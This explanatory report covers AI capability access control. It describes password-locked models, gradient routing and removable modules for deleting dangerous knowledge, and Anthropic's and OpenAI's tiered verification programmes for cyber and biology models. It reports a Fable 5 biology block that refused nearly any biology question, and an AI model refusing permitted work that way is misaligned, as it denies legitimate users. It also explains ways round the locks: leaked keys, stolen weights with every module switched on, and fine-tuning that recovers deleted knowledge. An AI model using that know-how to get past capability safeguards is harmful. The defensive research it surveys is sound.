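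Guessing the key is practically impossible. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10⁴⁵ combinations, and none of the wrong keys that Liu and colleagues tried worked. The key is much more likely to leak, because all approved users share the same fixed key and a single careless or dishonest user can open the lock for everyone. After a leak, the developer would have to train a new key into the model, and the old key would still work on copies already in circulation.

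One remedy is to keep the key from users. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a model with separate keys for general, coding and mathematical work. The service can attach the key itself, according to the user's role. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) use no keys in *Locket*. They wanted to sell features such as mathematics separately, so their service attaches small sets of extra weights, called adapters, that make the model refuse whatever a customer hasn't paid for. They report that the model refused every request for a locked feature and lost up to 7% of its performance on the others, and that at most 5% of attacks succeeded. They also found that four earlier password methods, including the one from Greenblatt and colleagues, damaged abilities that were supposed to stay unlocked.

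Both remedies stop users from sharing a key, but they require a server that the developer controls. Someone with the weights could run the model without a *Locket* adapter. Both designs are therefore similar to the adjustable refusal boundary in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also leaves the capability in the model.

### Confining knowledge to part of the network

If a developer deletes a capability from a model, a leaked key can't unlock it. But the capability is hard to find, because ordinary training spreads what a model learns across the whole network. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change every weight so that the model would predict that text better, and then adjusts all the weights.

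In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) reserve a region of the network for the dangerous subject and label text about it. When the model trains on labelled text, a mask blocks or weakens the gradient everywhere except in the reserved region, so most of the learning happens there. Other text updates the network as usual. After training, the developer deletes the region and briefly retrains the rest to repair the damage.

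In their largest language experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. After the repair training and a simulated attack, in which the researchers retrained the model on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. This means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on biology and 3% less on ordinary text. That shows some separation, but a 17% reduction leaves the model with much of its knowledge of virology.

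In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) separated the knowledge more strictly. Their method updates only the reserved weights on labelled text, and switches those weights off for part of the general text so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The reserved part consisted of 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer and one of 32 attention heads, the components that relate words to each other. After they deleted this part, the model did worse on biology than models trained without the biology articles. It also lost general knowledge equivalent to 5–6% of the training compute.

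Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biology until it matched a model whose biology knowledge had never been removed. This took 92 million tokens, the same number needed for a model trained without biology and related subjects. A model treated with a conventional unlearning method needed only 13 million. The original training text included about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need about two thirds as much biology text as the developer had used, far more than the single demonstration that opens some locks.

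Routing has two advantages over leaving the dangerous text out of training. First, the developer gets two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and, after the specialised weights are deleted, a reduced one for everybody else. Second, routing depends less on accurate labels, which are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. With routing, unlabelled text on a subject tends to update the weights that already specialise in it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled when training a small bilingual model. After deletion, the model kept only as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from about 1 million tokens.

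*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a way to remove knowledge on a much finer scale. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. They gave each article its own combination of 100 neurons per layer, drawn from a shared pool of 8,000. Switching off a combination removed facts found only in that article, and the model matched a standard one on general benchmarks. The method suits copyright claims better than access control, because facts repeated across articles survive in the shared part of the network. A developer locking virology would need to treat the whole subject as one source. The researchers tried something similar with the Harry Potter books, and their model resisted retraining that undid conventional unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

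### Modules for approved users

A developer with several sensitive subjects needs a separate lock for each, since a virologist has no need for exploit development. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing for this purpose. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. The layer's output is

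core(h) + a₁ × module₁(h) + a₂ × module₂(h) + …,

where h is the layer's input and each a is 1 if the user has approval for that subject and 0 if not. On virology text, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text, the program occasionally activates a random module so that the core works equally well with or without one.

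The alternative is to train the core without any dangerous text, freeze it, and train a separate adapter for each subject. The usual technique is LoRA, which stores the changes to the model in a compact form. Everyone gets the core, but only approved users also get the adapter.

Roland and colleagues compared the two with data filtering, which requires a separate model for every combination of subjects. They measured performance as a share of normal training. A score of 0.77 means that a model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did 77% of the way through its training. These are the results for a small model with 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories with certain topics locked:

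| Method | General text | Unlocked topics | Locked topics | Locked topics after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for locked topics look high because a story about aliens shares most of its language with other stories. Filtering is the fairer comparison, and GRAM nearly matches it with one training run. The attack, a short round of fine-tuning on the locked topics, undid almost all of the unlearning. LoRA's low score on general text suggests its adapters used too much of the fixed training budget.

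Stricter isolation lowers scores on general text and unlocked topics, and the developer can choose how strict to make it. When Roland and colleagues never let the core learn from the locked topics, it scored 0.69 on them without the modules, but the score on general text fell to 0.90 and the score on unlocked topics to 0.88. When they always let the core learn from the locked topics, the score on general text rose to 0.97 and the score on unlocked topics to 1.04, but the locked score also rose to 0.89, and an attack raised it to 0.97.

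They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching filtering, with little loss on general text. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four subjects at once, GRAM's virology score held steady, but the LoRA adapters interfered with one another and all of LoRA's scores fell. GRAM can therefore offer 16 combinations of access from one model. It also did better when half of the training text had no labels. In that test, on a model half the size, GRAM scored 0.60 on locked subjects, where lower is better, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85.

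Wybitul also suggests leaving the modules in place and checking the user's permissions whenever one becomes active. An attacker who suppressed the module to avoid the check would lose the knowledge inside it. Wybitul calls the idea entirely theoretical, and it would again depend on the developer's server.

### Published and stolen weights

Deletion, unlike keys, would let a developer publish the core for anyone to download and keep the virology module on its own servers for verified laboratories. Roland and colleagues mention open release as a possible use. The developer would have to keep the module secure, because an approved user who downloaded it could pass it on, and nobody could then revoke the leaked copy.

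Theft is harder to defend against because the a values in GRAM are only settings, and a thief who copies the whole model can set them all to 1. The method helps only if the developer stores the modules separately and the thief gets just the core. But serving approved users requires loading the core and modules together somewhere, and a thief could copy both there.

Removing the modules doesn't make the core permanently safe. The attack on the 800-million-parameter model used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1.3% of what the model was originally trained on. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model. Attackers can also put the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, since a model that wasn't trained on virology can still use information from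 a virology paper.

Across seven model sizes up to 5 billion parameters, removing a subject put larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size, and the attack recovered less. But Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post on the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Absolute ability determines how much an attacker can do, so a growing gap does not by itself make a published core safe.

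It is also unclear how much of a dangerous capability can be separated from the rest of a model. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "nearly impossible" to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general ability without degrading the model. The GRAM results are evidence against this for subjects such as virology, where much of the knowledge is specialist facts. Separation is more doubtful for cybersecurity. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networking, cryptography and operating systems, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Finding a flaw in a program probably depends at least as much on understanding code as on reading such papers, and no developer would delete a model's understanding of code.

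### Distance from deployment

No deployed access programme is known to use a trained key or removable modules. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that GRAM is not in any of the company's production models and adds that "we're not sure it ever will be". OpenAI says the restrictions in Daybreak come from classifiers, refusal training and separately trained models.

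The research models are much smaller than the models these companies sell, and the main tests of removal measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a proxy for what it can help someone do. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With modules, a developer must also decide what to lock before the most expensive stage of training begins. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards soon after launch. If the boundary had been in the weights, the company could have switched whole modules on or off, but it would have had to train the model again to move the boundary within a subject.

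## Verifying people and organisations for cybersecurity work

Without locks in the weights, developers have to decide which customers to trust with their strongest cyber models. Anthropic and OpenAI made very different choices in early 2026, but by December each had an entry tier for defensive work, a stricter tier for simulated attacks and a further check for its most sensitive service.

### Four claims in one application

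Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester who applies for an unlocked model is making four claims: that they are a particular person or company (identity), that they know how to do the work (competence), that they have the owners' permission to test the systems (authority), and that they want those systems repaired (intent). Any of these can be false while the others are true. A famous tester may not have permission to test a certain server, and a criminal can be highly skilled and give their real name.

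OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that wider access would require more confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Those are matters of identity and authority. The application rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also ask for evidence of competence. The table matches the main kinds of evidence to the claims they support:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
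|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and live selfie | Identity of a person | What the person plans to do |
| Business registration and company email address | Identity of an organisation | Who really controls it, and what each employee does |
| Professional certificates | Competence | Permission and intent |
| Credit for reported vulnerabilities | Competence, and some good conduct | Permission for the next system |
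| Client reference or redacted contract | Competence, and authority for a past job | Authority for the next job |
| Attestation that owners approve each test | Authority, on the applicant's word | Whether the statement is true |
| Attestation that staff pass background checks | Past conduct, on the employer's word | Present intent |

Anthropic requires individuals to show a physical identity document, not a photocopy, and may ask for a selfie taken during the check. The selfie makes it harder to apply with somebody else's passport, but a malicious applicant who uses their own will pass as easily as an honest one. Identity checks help mainly by deterring some attackers and keeping expelled users out, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expected.

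Certificates have a different weakness, which is that professional criminals can hold them too. Suppose that 80% of honest applicants hold a suitable certificate, along with 80% of professional criminals but only 5% of amateur attackers. By the rule given earlier for updating the odds of malice, requiring the certificate cuts the odds of admitting an amateur by a factor of 16 but doesn't change the odds of admitting a professional criminal. The requirement is still useful because amateurs gain a great deal from a capable model. Competence also makes accidents less likely, such as a test that knocks out a hospital's network, and increases the benefit of access because skilled users can do more with the answers.

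Credited vulnerability reports come closest to evidence of intent. Researchers who report a flaw are credited in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. They could have sold or used the flaw instead, so reporting it is some sign of good faith. But a minor flaw may be worth much less than access to the model, and a patient attacker could report a few to build a record.

Authority is also hard to verify because it changes with every system. Permission to test a bank's payment server may last a week and exclude the server next to it, whereas a certificate remains valid for years. A check on the applicant can therefore show at most that they usually work with permission.

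No document proves intent, and although Anthropic bans any request with stated malicious intent, few attackers will state it. Both companies therefore rely on the other three claims as indirect evidence of intent, and on monitoring to catch malicious users who passed the checks.

### Forty organisations or thousands of defenders

OpenAI was first, piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It expected many cyber-capable models to become widely available soon, including some with downloadable weights, and wanted defenders to have its best models before then. OpenAI committed $10 million in usage credits to defensive work and kept an invitation-only route for researchers who needed still more permissive models.

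Anthropic started with a much smaller group. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave 11 launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to release to the public. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which also develops frontier models. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

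Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to spread soon, and it wanted the owners of the most important software to fix their flaws first. Anthropic added in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release.

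OpenAI responded later in April. It planned to extend its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and added higher tiers with stricter verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

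OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed less than the comparison between 40 organisations and thousands of defenders suggests. The thousands were OpenAI's target for its whole programme. OpenAI gave the new, more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber only to approved users in the highest tier, and at first only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Anthropic was already planning a separate programme for security professionals who used its less capable Opus models.

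The models may also have differed in how dangerous they were. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a leaked draft in which Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A developer that believes this has good reason to give access to a small group first, whatever it thinks about choosing which organisations benefit.

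Matin's objection still has force, because companies outside the group also have flaws but no model to find them with. Anthropic's choice of partners partly answers it. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. When such a partner fixes its software, everyone who depends on that software benefits, even without access to Mythos. But this doesn't help a hospital that runs its own unusual program. Axios reported that many organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for their own access. The new members included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

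Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 through its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated high or critical in severity. The members' figures come from a survey that only some of them answered, so Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

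Finding a flaw improves security only once someone repairs it, and repair was slower than discovery. By June, checking, disclosing and patching the flaws the model found had become the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and started a further programme that sends engineers, as well as models, to operators of critical infrastructure. The benefit of an unlock therefore depends partly on whether its holder has the staff to act on the results, which identity documents do not show.

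### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had loosened safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. The new programme covers Mythos as well and has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
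| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations must also attest that they have basic account security. Anthropic doesn't ask this tier for certificates or past reports, and it aims to process applications in two days, which leaves little time to investigate anyone. It considers the tier suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, as well as for open-source maintainers and people who look for security flaws to earn rewards, known as bug bounties.

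Red Team Access requires much more, and the evidence depends on the applicant. A company with its own red team must show that it takes security seriously. It can do this with a current ISO 27001 certificate, which follows an outside audit of how a company manages information security, or with a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. It must also name the team's leader and approximate size, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply proof of skill, such as the testers' certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

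A security firm can qualify with one proof in its own name, such as a recent CVE credit or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. The one-year rule stops attackers from registering a company and applying immediately, although a well-funded group could register one in advance.

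A single accreditation is good evidence that an established firm is competent, but almost no evidence that it is authorised to work on a particular client's systems. Anthropic deals with this partly by limiting what approval covers. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems or do independent bug bounty research within the bounty programme's rules. A firm needs separate approval before it uses Claude for clients.

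Anthropic prefers evidence its reviewers can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while they wait. Anyone Anthropic turns down may apply again after seven days.

Specialized Access is for teams that already have permission to attack systems such as flight software or the networks that move money between banks. They must show that permission and list the tasks that Red Team Access would block. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, which may know things about an applicant that no company can find out, such as links between a respectable firm and a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's rules describe this only as collaboration and don't state whether the government can veto an applicant.

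Existing Glasswing members also move into this tier, although this fits the tier's description poorly. Anthropic recruited many of them to find and repair flaws in their own software, and Anthropic tells new applicants that most infrastructure operators doing defensive work don't need Specialized Access. Glasswing members seem to be included because they went through vetting earlier and because their software is important.

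Seat limits address a problem that vetting an organisation leaves open, namely what its individual employees will do. Suppose each approved user has a chance q of misusing the access or losing control of it. If users behave independently, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one user is a problem is 2.5% for 25 users, 7.2% for 75 and 63% for 1,000. Anthropic counts every administrator of an organisation's developer account as a user, accepts only members of the team named in the application, and suspends the whole organisation's access if it exceeds the limit. But the limit applies to each organisation separately. If 100 organisations each filled all 75 seats, the tier would have 7,500 users, and at the same q at least one of them would almost certainly be a problem.

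Defense Access has no such limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who don't do security work. Organisations on larger plans can restrict it to particular roles or projects, and Anthropic advises them to give each team the lowest tier it needs.

Some activities are off limits in every tier, including the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. A Specialized Access team may test whether an attacker could take over a power grid's controls, but may not use Claude to cause a blackout. Anthropic's biology safeguards also remain in place after approval.

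### From Trusted Access to Daybreak Red

OpenAI's programme became stricter and more elaborate as its models improved. By May 2026 it had the three levels of access that OpenAI illustrated with the React flaw. In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Red, which were both initially open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November individuals could apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says some may hold Red as an exception.

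An organisation that applies may have to describe its cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants help with and the account it will use. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI's published criteria are more general than Anthropic's lists of documents, which makes it harder for applicants to know what to send, including those who plan to forge it.

One of OpenAI's criteria is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This concerns how much good the access would do and has little to do with whether the applicant is trustworthy. Anthropic similarly chose Glasswing partners by how many people depended on them. Considering benefit makes sense because a greater benefit can justify a slightly greater risk, but it also means that honest applicants can be passed over because their access would do less good.

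Red requires a separate application with stronger verification, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. When GPT-6 Cyber launched on 5 November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This should help honest testers, whose main worry is that the model will go beyond the client's server and test someone else's. But the training can't ensure that the person setting the scope has the authority to do so.

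### Why an old approval buys less on a new model

Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on the more powerful GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI requires more trust in a company before loosening Astra's safeguards.

Recall that unlocking pays when the odds of malice are below B/H, the ratio of benefit to harm. If a new model multiplies the benefit by b and the harm by h, the highest acceptable odds become

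(b/h) × (B/H).

If the new model doubles the benefit and makes the harm ten times as large, the acceptable odds that a user is malicious fall to a fifth of what they were. A check that was just strict enough for the old model then lets in five times as many malicious users as is acceptable for the new one. The developer can require better evidence from users, allow them to do less, or improve its monitoring enough to reduce the harm.

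OpenAI chose to demand better evidence, since Red loosens the safeguards on Astra. Its help page doesn't give a reason, but the models' ratings suggest that Astra's greater hacking ability is one. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached "critical" hacking ability in safety tests, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber only reached "High". The UK AI Security Institute's results on Zero Energy also support this explanation.

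Astra's capability may not fully explain the restriction, because Blue also doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers, which suggests it thinks better safeguards could make up for the weaker vetting. Until then, it tells these customers to switch to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna if they need fewer refusals, so defenders with this entry-level approval must choose between OpenAI's best general model and one that will help with more of their work.

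Anthropic handled the same problem by permitting newcomers to its programme a narrower range of work. In September, when the programme had only one level, Anthropic told a successful applicant by email that it would no longer block dual-use work by default, including "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). A month later, the entry tier included Mythos, a much more capable model, but penetration testing and red-teaming had moved to Red Team Access, a higher tier that individuals can't get. Anthropic can make such changes fairly easily by adjusting its classifiers for each tier.

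### Securing the account

This vetting is wasted if an attacker can steal an approved account. Passwords are easy to steal through phishing, in which attackers trick users into typing them into a fake website. A code sent by text message doesn't help much, because attackers can collect it the same way and enter it on the real site within seconds.

A hardware security key closes this gap. When the user signs in, the real site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the site's address, and the key signs both with a secret that never leaves the device. A fake site has a different address, so any signature it obtains is useless on the real one. Security specialists call this phishing-resistant sign-in.

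OpenAI tightened its rules in steps. From June 2026 it required individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and codes sent by email or text. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems were phishing-resistant. In August OpenAI announced that every individual account in Daybreak would need a hardware key from 1 September, though it eventually gave existing members until 1 October. A passkey stored in software, which may be copied between a user's devices, can count as a second way to sign in but can't replace the physical key.

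Under this rule, an honest user who loses every sign-in method and the recovery keys may never get the account back. The rule is also stricter for individuals than for organisations, whose own assurances OpenAI accepts. For GPT-6 Cyber, however, OpenAI itself verifies the organisation's security setup and checks that API requests come from approved network addresses.

Requests sent by programs need separate protection, because a program can't touch a hardware key. It usually identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic currently requires organisations with Defense Access to replace these keys at least every seven days. That limits the damage from an old leak, but someone with a stolen key could use the strongest models to do a lot of harm in much less time.

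From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer accept static or long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends that organisations move to workload identity federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived credential. In the developer console, the two higher tiers already require administrators to turn off API keys. Organisations in those tiers must also attest that they carry out background checks, restrict outgoing network connections and control the devices that testers use. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

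Anthropic's software enforces some of these conditions. A project in the console stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, so a careless administrator can't ignore the rule on API keys. For background checks, Anthropic has only the organisation's attestation that they took place. None of these measures stops approved users from misusing their own accounts.

### How far the programmes have converged

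In April, Anthropic's strongest cyber model was available to around 50 organisations. By December it had become cheaper and easier to get. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens once a partner's credits ran out, whereas Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 for the current version. OpenAI instead narrowed access. It first promised access to thousands of individuals, but by November it was offering its strongest cyber model to a few organisations that had passed two approvals beyond the entry tier.

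Both companies now admit individuals only to the entry tier, reserve advanced attack work for organisations and treat account security as part of the check. Both also reach other defenders through vetted security companies, which can build the models into products and services without giving customers direct access. The companies reached these similar rules from opposite starting points, which suggests that their dispute over picking winners mattered less than how dangerous each thought its current model was and how much it trusted its safeguards.

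Anthropic and OpenAI still differ over what an entry-level approval should unlock. Anthropic, which began with a closed group of users, now offers individuals the stronger unlocked model. For example, an independent bug bounty hunter with a passport, a paid account and a hardware key can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and, if approved, use Mythos 5.2 to confirm a suspected flaw, but not to develop exploits as a red team would. The same person can apply for Blue at OpenAI and get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards.

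## Access programmes for biology models

A company can give a penetration tester permission to attack its servers, and if the test goes wrong, the company bears most of the damage. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a modified virus might infect. A virologist who applies for an unlocked model can prove identity and competence much as a security tester does, but the closest they can come to proving authority is to show that an institution has approved the work and supervises it.

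### What a biology check can rely on

In the United States, many research institutions already have Institutional Biosafety Committees, which review experiments with engineered genetic material. They follow guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, introduced nearly 50 years ago. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing those guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, strengthens the committees and reduces administrative requirements for low-risk research. An AI developer that asks users for a committee's approval gets the judgement of people who know the laboratory, which a passport check doesn't provide.

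The coverage is patchy, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance. No overarching law carries enforceable penalties outside the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain dangerous organisms and toxins. The committees also review laboratory work, but a scientist may ask a model to design a molecule months before proposing any experiment.

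Biological harm may be irreversible too. A company can restore its data and repair the flaw after a cyberattack, but nobody can recall a spreading virus. This could make H, the harm per malicious user in the earlier condition for unlocking, enormous even if most attempts fail.

Developers have more time to respond to biological misuse than to a cyberattack. The fastest attack on the Zero Energy network took a little over five hours, while someone with dangerous biological instructions still needs materials, equipment and probably weeks of laboratory work. In that time, the developer may notice a suspicious account, or a DNA supplier may refuse an order. But closing the account doesn't remove answers the user has already copied.

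In biology, as in cybersecurity, the content of a request alone is a poor guide to the user's intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Another example is captopril, a high blood pressure drug whose developers began by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

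### OpenAI's four programmes

OpenAI set up its first biology programme after it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and classified it as highly capable in biology. It later added three others, which differ in the model they offer and the customers they admit:

| Programme | What it offers | Who may join |
|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | More detailed dual-use answers | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement |
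| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work | Vetted organisations |
| GPT-Rosalind | A model specialised in life sciences | US enterprise customers from April 2026, eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September |
| Rosalind Biodefense | GPT-Rosalind for defensive work | Vetted developers, selected US government and allied partners |

All four biology programmes are designed for organisations or teams, whereas the cyber programme's entry tier, Daybreak Blue, also admits individuals. An independent biologist has no institution to vouch for their work.

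OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Members get fuller answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block anything associated with weaponisation. Institutions had to request an application from their OpenAI account representative, which made the programme hard to access for anyone who wasn't already a sizeable customer.

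OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has a public form and more explicit conditions. Applicants must show their identity, their workplace and their authority to apply for the organisation. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", presumably the checks investors make before buying into a biotech company.

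The terms also call for the customer to have staff misconduct policies with a channel for reporting concerns, and controls on insider risk, such as periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. A named person must watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend the service without a refund. If someone uses the customer's credentials in a way that breaks the terms, the customer must cover any resulting third-party claims, unless it is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to this.

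These conditions suit biology better than cybersecurity. A day's delay in reporting a stolen account would be far too long for a model that can take over a network in an afternoon, but it may be soon enough to stop a laboratory project. The liability clause also gives the institution a financial reason to care about what its scientists do. The weakness of these conditions is that much of the evidence consists of attestations, and a university may have an excellent misconduct policy that the scientists in a particular laboratory haven't read.

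OpenAI applies similar tests for access to its most capable biology model. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists the requirements as legitimate research with a clear public benefit, governance that can prevent misuse, and access limited to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI first released the model in April as a research preview for US enterprise customers. Early customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI ended the preview in September, when it opened the programme to eligible organisations outside the US, and published prices took effect on 5 October.

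OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind mainly to be better at biology, whereas it trained its first Cyber model mainly to refuse less. In April, GPT-Rosalind beat the general GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research work such as finding literature and designing protocols. Its biggest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. These results don't make it drastically different from a mainline model, and many laboratories could probably do most of their work with a mainline model that blocked fewer requests.

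OpenAI also tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at generating sequences. The comparison used 57 earlier scores from human experts. Taking the best of ten flatters the model. If each attempt were no better than a randomly chosen expert's, and the attempts were independent, the best of n would on average fall at the

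n/(n + 1)

point of the human distribution. For ten attempts that is 10/11, or about the 91st percentile. The prediction result is therefore somewhat better than chance selection among experts would give, and the generation result is not. The human scores may themselves have been the best of several tries, in which case the model did better than this calculation suggests.

OpenAI chooses users for Rosalind Biodefense, launched in May, by the good they might do. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, OpenAI pays for outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind in tools for detecting outbreaks, modelling epidemics and screening. Government partners can use it to plan responses and develop treatments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, is using it to try to develop vaccines faster, including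 one for a strain of Ebola that has no licensed vaccine. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to build it into a system that screens mutant enzymes, partly to characterise biological threats. That last project would look alarming from an anonymous account, and checking the institution is most useful for this sort of work.

### Fable 5's biology block

OpenAI offered biologists a specialised model in April. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model, which answered almost no biology questions. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain this was enough, because models had become better at real scientific tasks and it worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research. It therefore chose the broad fallback to Opus 4.8 described earlier.

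The rerouting quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) complained that the safeguards were so sensitive that they barred "any question about biology", giving an example from its author's own use. The complaint was sharper because Anthropic had launched the model with claims about drug design that most drug designers couldn't test.

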